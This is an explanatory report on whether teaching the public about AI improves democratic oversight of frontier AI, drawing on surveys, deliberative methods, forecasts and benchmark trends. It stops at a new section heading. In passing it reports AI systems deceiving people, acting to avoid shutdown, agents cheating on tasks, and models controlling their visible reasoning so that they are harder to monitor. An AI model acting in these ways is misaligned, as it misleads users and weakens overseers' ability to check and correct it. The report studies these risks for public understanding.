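# Does public understanding of AI change democratic oversight of frontier development?

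## What it means for a public to understand AI and to oversee it

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field know about how AI systems work, what those systems can and cannot do, and what dangers they may bring. Many governments now try to raise it. Taiwan requires lessons on AI from middle school onward, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists education initiatives in the United States, the European Union and China. One democratic argument for these efforts is that people who understand a technology should be better able to say how their governments ought to control it. That argument is incomplete for the most advanced systems, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and most of what people can learn is about those already in use.

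A voter who learns that chatbots invent facts, such as the nonexistent court decisions that some lawyers have cited in briefs, may not become better at judging the danger of the next generation of systems. She might reason that a machine that cannot get a citation right is unlikely to escape its makers' control. She might also conclude that companies are selling a product whose behaviour they cannot predict, and will do the same with a stronger one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, classes invented facts as a reliability problem. It treats loss of control as a separate risk, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Loss of control would take far greater capabilities than systems had when the report was written, including the ability to evade oversight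 and carry out long-term plans. Knowing that chatbots invent facts therefore does not settle what the voter should think about later systems, and only evidence can show what she will think.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A general-purpose system can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Survey respondents who answer a question about "AI" may be thinking of the chatbot on their phone rather than either definition.

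Democratic oversight covers the ways citizens can influence or check AI development, through votes, laws, regulators, consultations and assemblies. It requires citizens to have a view about frontier AI and a way to convey it to people with power over developers.

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI works and what it can and cannot do. Researchers increasingly treat knowledge of AI's limitations and risks as a core part of it, which *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes as a move toward "critical AI literacy". The risks fall into two broad groups. Present harms are damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control.

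A person can know a good deal about AI's current limits and almost nothing about the rate of progress or the arguments about future risk. A lesson on chatbot errors, for example, covers only the limits. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level science questions yet struggling to count the objects in an image. They also estimated in February 2026 that AI agents, systems that act with limited human oversight, could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That estimate is now out of date. The arguments about future risk concern conditions that do not yet hold. They write that loss of control, for example, would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity.

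Many researchers measure what people know about AI by asking them to rate themselves on statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", an item from the survey that Zhang and colleagues gave to Taiwanese teachers. Others set questions with right answers. The same teachers had to say which of four classroom tasks called for a chatbot at a high "temperature", the setting that makes its output more varied (brainstorming was correct). Among the 288 teachers who completed both parts, self-ratings and test scores were only weakly related. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other comparisons and found a correlation of .055, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. All three came from one research programme, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a badly made test does not seem to explain the low correlation, because in one of those studies,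 with 514 German-speaking adults, test scores correlated .58 with another knowledge test and only .04 with self-ratings.

Measured and self-reported knowledge therefore need separate treatment, which helps explain why the literature on AI knowledge and attitudes is hard to interpret. In the survey behind *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), self-rated knowledge of AI had no significant effect, and earlier studies of how knowledge relates to risk perception have had mixed findings. A null result like this concerns people's confidence in their knowledge and leaves open whether teaching them facts well would have an effect.

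### Three expectations

#### Learning the limits corrects hype

People who overrate AI tend to check it too little. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They corrected fewer of the errors when correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, belief in what AI can do mattered more than personal experience or knowledge, and such beliefs can include basic misconceptions.

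A citizen who has seen a fluent answer turn out to be false has a reason to ask who tested a system and under what conditions. She may also understand that a high score in a laboratory test does not guarantee good performance at work. These habits are useful for overseeing frontier developers because they lead her to favour outside testing and incident reports over company assurances. They apply equally to exaggerated warnings. Verí reviews a test of 800 internet users in Israel that gives some support for this. Those who scored higher on how to evaluate knowledge claims, and on AI's place in society, trusted generative AI less. That is a correlation, and distrusting a chatbot is not the same as having a considered view of catastrophic risk.

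#### Learning the limits makes people complacent

Those who argue the opposite accept all of these facts about present systems. But a limit applies to particular systems at a particular date, and people may remember it long after they forget when it applied. Catastrophic risk also grows with capability, so a lesson about what current systems cannot do can falsely reassure people about the more capable, more dangerous systems that follow.

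AI's uneven progress makes this mistake easier to make. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, while leading systems still failed at tasks that looked simpler. Someone who knows only about the failures will probably underestimate how well AI can hack. Testers could also miss dangerous capabilities, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A public that has learned to be unimpressed by AI could push its representatives to wait.

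Defenders of AI literacy can answer that a good lesson includes how AI's abilities are changing. The disagreement then depends on whether ordinary people take "AI cannot do this" to describe a lasting limit of the technology or only what it can't do yet. Researchers can find out by asking separate questions about today's systems and later ones. The same person may well become more accurate about today's systems and less accurate about later ones.

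#### Values, trust and institutions matter more than knowledge

Both arguments so far assume that information changes public opinion and that public opinion changes policy. Scholars of science communication have long criticised the first assumption, which they call the information deficit model (or knowledge deficit model). According to this model, the public distrusts science and new technology mainly because it knows too little, and experts can restore trust by supplying the missing knowledge. Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* describes an asymmetric relation between experts and passive recipients. According to Nerlich (2017), the label entered social science in the 1980s and was used mostly by critics.

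Their best-known evidence comes from climate change. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 US adults to rate the seriousness of climate risk from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers. Higher scorers worried very slightly less, though they should have worried more if ignorance caused low concern. Ratings differed much more between people with opposed social values. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranking and resist collective interference, averaged 3.15, while "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective provision, averaged 7.4. The gap between the two groups was wider among people with higher test scores, and the same pattern appeared for nuclear power.

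Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One citizen's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can damage her standing with friends and coworkers. People who reason more skillfully are better at finding evidence for what their group already believes, or at explaining contrary evidence away. Kahan and colleagues offered this explanation provisionally and asked for experiments to test it.

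The correlations are small: concern rose slightly with knowledge in one group (r = 0.08) and fell slightly in the other (r = −0.12). Across the whole sample, less concerned people averaged 12.6 correct answers out of 22 and more concerned people 12.3, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk*. Nobody taught the respondents anything, and the questions covered matters such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, which has no bearing on climate policy. In July 2026, Besley and Yeo argued in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* that the evidence shows only that textbook science knowledge is weakly linked to pro-science attitudes. Information about risks and benefits, social norms, or whether a source deserves trust can change beliefs and feelings, even when the communication is one-way. A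 lesson on what AI systems can do is closer to this kind of information than to a quiz about electrons. The climate findings are therefore a warning of what may happen if opinions on AI become a mark of group membership, but they are a poor guide to what a single lesson will do before then.

Research on AI itself gives the argument from values some support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed German survey data and found that awareness of AI was linked to exposure to information, whereas support for regulation was linked to trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. The study covered regulation in general, with no separate measure for frontier systems, and like the climate study it shows only associations.

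The institutional half of the argument holds even if learning about AI changes people's minds. A parliament may still have no bill before it, parties may not compete on the issue, and the developers may be in another country. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and found broad public support for careful management and regulation of AI, alongside low to middling trust in technology companies and often in governments too. If support is already broad, more knowledge may add little, and the obstacle lies in turning public opinion into political decisions.

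### What would count as better judgement

It is fairly easy to collect evidence that people changed their minds, but deciding whether their judgment improved requires a standard, and at least four are available.

One measure of understanding is calibration, or how well stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a well-calibrated person gives a 20 per cent chance to each of fifty events, about ten of them occur. Researchers can check calibration on near-term questions, such as whether a system will pass a particular exam by a particular date, but not on human extinction, because nobody could score the forecasts afterwards. They can compare the public's forecasts with those of experts instead, but experts disagree about such risks. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention given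 how severe it could be. The experts differ on what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them, so an average of their forecasts may not match any expert's view.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026, taken before and after Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from around 50 to around 70 per cent. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without that assumption, was 5 per cent. The audience's estimate, already far from the researchers', moved further from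 it and closer to Soares's own view, so whether it improved depends on which view is the standard. Comparing a public's estimate with expert opinion can show that the estimate is unusual, but not that it is wrong.

Another standard is whether people tell different risks apart. A voter who learns about invented citations has good reason to worry more about false information, but much less reason to change her view of AI-assisted biological weapons. If she becomes more worried about every risk, the lesson has probably changed her mood. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic overall but more worried about certain risks or uses, which is roughly what we would expect if they tell risks apart. *Understanding support for AI regulation*, by contrast, found that fear that AI may become uncontrollable went together with concern about misinformation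 and weak regulation. Respondents may not distinguish these risks, or they may see poor governance as a common cause. Only follow-up questions about their reasons could show which.

A further test is whether an opinion holds up against counterarguments. An opinion that collapses at the first competent objection reflects little judgement, and a government would be unwise to base a law on it. Researchers can present the strongest opposing case and ask again, or ask again some weeks later. They need to distinguish stability from confidence, which also rose among the Harvard audience. A stubborn person passes this test without having learned anything, so it is of little use by itself.

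The last standard is whether the policies a person backs fit her values. It suits questions on which experts disagree, because it does not require anyone to know the true level of risk. In the paired-choice experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between two proposals for regulating AI that differed in purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), in who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and in level (national or international). Repeated choices of this kind show what respondents will give up to get what they want. A researcher could then check whether those who put safety first choose policies that serve it. But someone has to decide which policies do, and experts disagree about that too. The climate study gives another reason for caution. A person's values should shape the policies she backs but not her estimates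 of danger, and someone whose risk estimates always suit her politics would still do well on this test.

### How the three methods work

#### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns respondents to groups. One group might read a short text about chatbot errors, while the control group reads nothing or an unrelated text. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researchers compare the groups' average answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and prior knowledge, so if their averages differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference.

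Respondents in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and having come to believe that its largest model has subjective experience. The scenario had a version with safeguards, a version without them, and a control. Among members of the public, average support differed by nearly one point on a five-point scale between the versions with and without safeguards.

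The method isolates a cause, and can do so cheaply with thousands of people. But respondents read alone for a few minutes, with nobody to question, and most will not see the opposing argument unless the researchers include it. Without a follow-up survey, no one knows whether the effect lasted even a few days, let alone until an election. Wording also matters a great deal, so a result for one text may not hold for another on the same subject.

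#### Deliberative Polls

A Deliberative Poll is meant to establish what a public would think if it had time and good information. The organisers poll a random sample of the population. Participants receive documents and videos that set out the issue and the arguments on each side. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, agree on questions, and put these to a panel of experts with differing views. They then answer the original questionnaire again.

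Opinion can change between the two polls for reasons other than deliberation, such as an AI scandal in the news that week. Well-designed polls therefore include a control group of comparable people who answer both questionnaires but do not deliberate. The analyst then calculates the difference in differences, which is the change among participants minus the change in the control group. If support for licensing AI developers rises from 40 to 55 per cent among participants and from 42 to 47 per cent in the control group, the difference in differences is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points.

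The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the event, which is doubtful if the people who agreed to attend were more curious or more persuadable. Kestin and Soares had no control group, which is a considerably bigger problem, and the 89 people whose answers they could match had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their results describe that audience, but cannot show how the same talk would affect a random sample or how much of the change came from a wish to agree with the speaker.

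Even in a well-run Deliberative Poll, participants receive briefing materials, discussion and expert answers together, so comparing them with the control group does not show which of these caused any change in opinion. Much also depends on who writes the briefing materials. If they cover present harms at length and catastrophic risk in a paragraph, participants will form considered views mainly about present harms. The wider public has not deliberated, and may not recognise the result as its own opinion.

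#### Citizens' assemblies

*Assembling an Assembly Guide*, by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, defines an assembly as a group of people who are chosen by lottery and broadly represent their community. Before the assembly meets, the organisers settle the question, the budget and the timetable. They usually invite people at random, then hold a second lottery among the volunteers so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. The members spend significant time learning about the issue and deliberating with the help of facilitators. They look for common ground and write recommendations for policymakers and the community.

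A citizens' assembly produces a text, while a Deliberative Poll produces a table of opinions. Assembly members can therefore propose ideas that weren't on any questionnaire, attach conditions and give reasons. DemocracyNext counts more than 600 uses of the method and credits it partly to the idea that many diverse people decide better together than a more uniform group.

Assemblies provide weaker evidence about learning. Many have no control group, and some never measure members' opinions at the start, so an outsider cannot tell what the sessions changed. A search for common ground can also hide disagreement, which is a serious loss on a subject that divides experts. Unlike most survey experiments, however, assemblies produce written recommendations whose influence on decisions can be traced. An observer can check whether a ministry replied to each recommendation and whether any were written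 into law. These outcomes depend largely on what the authority promised before the first session.

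## What people think AI can do, and how quickly that goes out of date

In autumn 2025, many US adults knew about AI's everyday uses, but fewer knew about the abilities that bear most on frontier risk. These findings come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Respondents judged whether AI could already do various things and, if not, when it might. Many knew that it could recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer still knew that it could act to avoid being shut down.

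About a quarter of the sample got at least 12 of the 16 answers right, and 15 per cent got seven or fewer. The high scorers were more hopeful about some benefits and more worried about every risk on the list. Possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop "superhuman AI" for 79 per cent of high scorers and 48 per cent of low scorers. The survey described such AI as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scoring may have produced some of this pattern, because respondents earned points for believing that AI can deceive people or resist shutdown, and anyone who believes that already has a reason to worry.

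Only 15 per cent of high scorers thought that something would prevent superhuman AI from being developed, compared with 36 per cent of people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert. Bryson Gillette also found that these self-declared experts had views on regulation closer to those of the low scorers. Relying on self-ratings would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion about what informed people think.

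In 2024, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked 1,026 adults in Sweden whether AI would lead to six developments, and when (*When Will AI Transform Society?*, 2025). Most (83 per cent) expected major medical breakthroughs, but far fewer expected any of the other five. Superintelligent machines beyond human control were expected by 34 per cent, and just under one in ten expected them within ten years. Only 28 per cent thought computers or robots would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans.

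Oddly, more people expected machines to escape human control than to match humans at work. The wording may explain some of this, since "all types of jobs" includes physical ones, and a machine could be superintelligent without being able to do physical work. Wording affects specialists' answers too. In a 2023 survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116.

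The Swedish study also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. Optimists made up 47 per cent and sceptics, who expected little from AI of any kind, 11 per cent. The remaining 42 per cent were ambivalent, and most of them expected both medical advances and serious harms. People who rated their own knowledge as good had 2.78 times higher odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but self-rated knowledge did not reliably distinguish optimists from the ambivalent group. That second division matters more for oversight, because 65 per cent of the ambivalent group expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 11 per cent of the optimists. Among respondents who gave a date for uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge higher tended to give slightly later dates.

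### Where the public and experts disagree

Experts and the public agree more about AI's faults than about its benefits. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. About two thirds of the public and 70 per cent of the experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. But 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64 per cent, compared with 39 per cent of the experts).

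Such results suggest that the public fears AI's effects on jobs and daily life more than experts do, though experts are more worried about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs a panel that puts the same questions to experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 forecasts about AI's abilities and spread. The public expected less progress than experts in 71 per cent of them and more in 21 per cent.

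The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cover two rounds from spring 2026, which add forecasts about software work and harm. The table gives each group's median forecast, except in the last row. The figures for driverless cars date from 2025.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
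|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Share of the group expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 58% | 70% |

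The public expects slower progress than the experts and fewer disasters than either of the other groups, yet is less hopeful about AI overall. These views are consistent, because a person may think that AI will put people out of work and make them worse at hard decisions without becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who believes this has good reason to want rules for AI at work, but less reason to want them for the next generation of models. Optimism can also go together with a high estimate of danger, since the superforecasters gave the highest figures for both.

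One question seems to break the pattern, but its results are a poor guide to how likely either group thought rapid progress was. The public gave a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 an average of 26 per cent, and the experts gave it 23. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for events, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises this wording. A respondent who was nearly certain of slow progress could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

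Experts on AI risk gave more alarming figures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel estimated that, if governments and companies carried on as before, 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5 per cent. The estimate for that risk fell to 12 per cent with practical and affordable safeguards.

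These numbers are hard to reconcile with the other expert panel's. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress was rapid. Much of the gap must come from definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, as well as harm to democracy on a civilisational scale, so false information, a present harm, could receive a 13 per cent chance of catastrophe. The choice of experts probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues' panel were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

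The specialists also disagreed on what to worry about. The most common concern was weapons and cyberattacks, yet only 27 per cent named it among their top three. So a teacher telling the public "what experts think" about catastrophic risk would first have to choose a panel and a definition, and that choice could change the answer more than twentyfold.

All this evidence comes from a few surveys, mostly American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that, across more than 30 countries, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans expect less of it.

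### Forecasts that events have tested

Expertise does not guarantee accurate forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and notes a historical tendency to place human-level AI some 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast is made. The better check is to wait and score the forecasts against what happens.

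In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about threats to humanity from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that a comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, with about the accuracy expected of someone at the third percentile of the main group. That result covers climate and weapons as well as AI, so it does not show how well the public judges AI in particular.

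The better forecasters were also wrong about AI, nearly always by underestimating its progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had put a 2.3 per cent chance on AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

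Later forecasts have done better over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, though the forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. Longer forecasts still go out of date quickly. In summer 2025 the median expert gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. In November 2026 AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single event cannot prove a 20 per cent forecast wrong, but this one fits the earlier run of underestimates.

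The public's expectations have been least accurate for software. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half, with 80 per cent success. The public's median forecast was that this would rise to three hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes. By December leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is a looser standard than 80 per cent success, but the public's median forecast of 2037 for eight-hour tasks already looks far too late.

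People also don't seem to revise their views as fast as the systems change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large an impact AI would have by 2040, on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20, and the public's by 0.07 (from 7.18 to 7.25).

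### How a true lesson expires

In March 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 test was a clear example of something that people could do and AI could not. It puts the player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve all of the environments and that frontier models scored under 1 per cent.

In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The teacher's example was out of date within eight months. On an older test of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored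 3 per cent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent eighteen months later.

AI has also improved quickly at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test in July 2026. People who learned in 2025 that AI could not match skilled human forecasters were right at the time, but their knowledge was out of date a year later.

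The answer keys of AI literacy tests also go out of date. In 2025, Bryson Gillette gave credit for knowing that AI could not run a successful company. A respondent who gives that answer in a later survey may be showing only that her knowledge is old.

### The score and the trend

Suppose two people took different classes in March 2026. Ruth learned only the current score on one test: frontier models got less than 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Paul learned this too, but also learned how scores on two older tests had risen. Murphy and colleagues report that the best result on FrontierMath rose from about 1 per cent in June 2024 to 29 per cent in August 2025. Epoch AI reports that scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent over 2025.

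A friend asks both of them what the best score on ARC-AGI-3 will be a year later. Ruth knows only one number and not how fast it is changing, so she will probably guess a few per cent. Paul can work out that FrontierMath scores rose by 28 points in 14 months, or about 24 points a year, and that OSWorld scores rose by 48 points a year. Since the best ARC-AGI-3 score starts near zero, he would guess between 24 and 48 per cent by March 2027.

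Both were too low, because the best standard score had reached 79 per cent by November. But Paul's error was much smaller. He also expected change, so he would have raised his forecast after a score of 30 per cent that summer, while Ruth might have dismissed the score as a fluke or never heard of it.

There is some evidence for Paul's method. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't prove that trends in AI will continue. Paul's teacher could also have misled him by picking only tests on which scores had risen quickly. A fair lesson would include failed predictions of rapid progress, such as the many about driverless cars.

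Paul's advantage is smaller when estimating the risk of catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. Suppose Ruth and Paul accept both figures and, for simplicity, consider only slow and rapid progress. If Ruth gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, her estimate of the risk is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 per cent. If Paul gives it a 50 per cent chance, his estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 per cent.

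Learning about the trend roughly doubled Paul's estimate, enough to matter to anyone deciding how much oversight to support. But the 2 and the 10 depend on what powerful systems would tend to do, who would use them and which safeguards would hold, not on the test scores. Someone who thinks developers will solve these problems could know every score and still put the risk close to zero.

The scores have other flaws as a measure of danger. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70 to 100 per cent because of a change of set-up, which did not make the model more dangerous. Once a model scores 100, the test cannot measure further progress. Skill at short-range forecasting also does not settle disagreements about long-range risk. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions with known answers and their estimates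 of existential risk. A public that could forecast AI progress well might still be as divided about extinction as the experts are.

### Limits that last longer

People who favor teaching the public about AI's limits can reply that puzzle scores were always a poor thing to teach. Some weaknesses, such as unreliable answers, vulnerability to misuse and reasoning that outsiders cannot follow, have persisted through several generations of models. A citizen who learned about these in 2024 would still have been broadly right at the end of 2026.

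There is good evidence that AI systems are still unreliable, though the size of the problem varies a great deal between models. In a test of seven chatbots, 14 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, November 2026). Gray Swan, a security company, ran AI agents through 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat on their tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) shows that the best model cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and the worst in 62.8 per cent. The general lesson that AI agents sometimes cheat should therefore stay accurate for longer than any particular rate.

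Misuse has also continued as models have improved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This shows that safeguards on the leading companies' products do not stop determined people, though it does not measure how well those safeguards work against everyone else.

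The strongest case is unclear reasoning, which has become more of a problem as models have improved. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing them. This is a limitation of the people who supervise AI as much as of AI itself, and it bears directly on loss of control. If Ruth's teacher had spent the hour on it, the lesson would have been true in March and more important by December, though Ruth would not have learned from it how fast the models were improving.

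## What happens when people are told that AI makes mistakes

A lesson on AI's limits can stay accurate for years without improving anyone's judgement of risk. Researchers have compared people who know more about AI with people who know less, and have tested what users do after reading about its errors. Nearly all of this work concerns chatbots and other products already on sale. It gives a fair picture of how warnings affect trust, but provides much less evidence about views of frontier AI.

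### People who know less are keener to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally more willing to use AI. Most people assume the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed for the paper at a European insurance company said, probably wrongly, that they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

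The tests measured knowledge rather than confidence. One had 25 multiple-choice questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. The other had one question for each of 17 skills that make up AI literacy. The researchers asked two chatbots to write questions for this test and chose among them.

Their comparison of 27 countries used an index of each country's AI "talent", based on job titles, coursework and programming activity, rather than either test. It combined the index with a late 2021 Ipsos survey that asked people whether they agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. Agreement was about six percentage points lower in countries with twice the talent score, or just under four points lower after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. But the index mostly reflects how many specialists a country has, so it is a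 poor measure of what ordinary citizens know.

The studies of individuals are better evidence. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments. Among 401 online workers, lower scorers reported using AI tools more often, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and interest in technology. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, lower scorers had a weaker preference for humans over AI in tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story.

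Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who believes that only a person with a sense of humour can tell whether a joke is funny may be awed when a machine does it, but someone who knows the machine is matching patterns will be less impressed. Agreement with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" accounted for part of the link between low scores and enthusiasm.

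Only the last study assigned people to conditions at random. It compared tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, with related tasks that do not, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Lower scorers were keener than higher scorers to give AI the editorial kind of task, and less keen to give it the fact-checking kind. This is good evidence that the type of task matters. It does not show that teaching people about AI would make them less keen to give it tasks, because the researchers did not teach participants about AI in any of the studies.

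In a study of 1,000 people, lower scorers were more willing to use AI even though they rated it as less capable and were more afraid that it would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or take away their humanity or their ability to connect with one another. A person one standard deviation below the average test score was about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point fear scale than a person equally far above it. The difference in willingness to use AI was only about 0.2 points.

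Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous someone thinks it is. A person can enjoy a chatbot and still fear where the technology is heading. If a lesson makes her use it less, she has not necessarily become more worried about advanced AI, and she may even be less worried.

In Bryson Gillette's survey, by contrast, people who scored higher on the AI literacy test were more worried. But that test gave points for knowing about AI deception and resistance to shutdown, while Tully and colleagues tested general competence with AI. Whether AI literacy goes with worry may depend largely on what the test covers.

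### What warnings change

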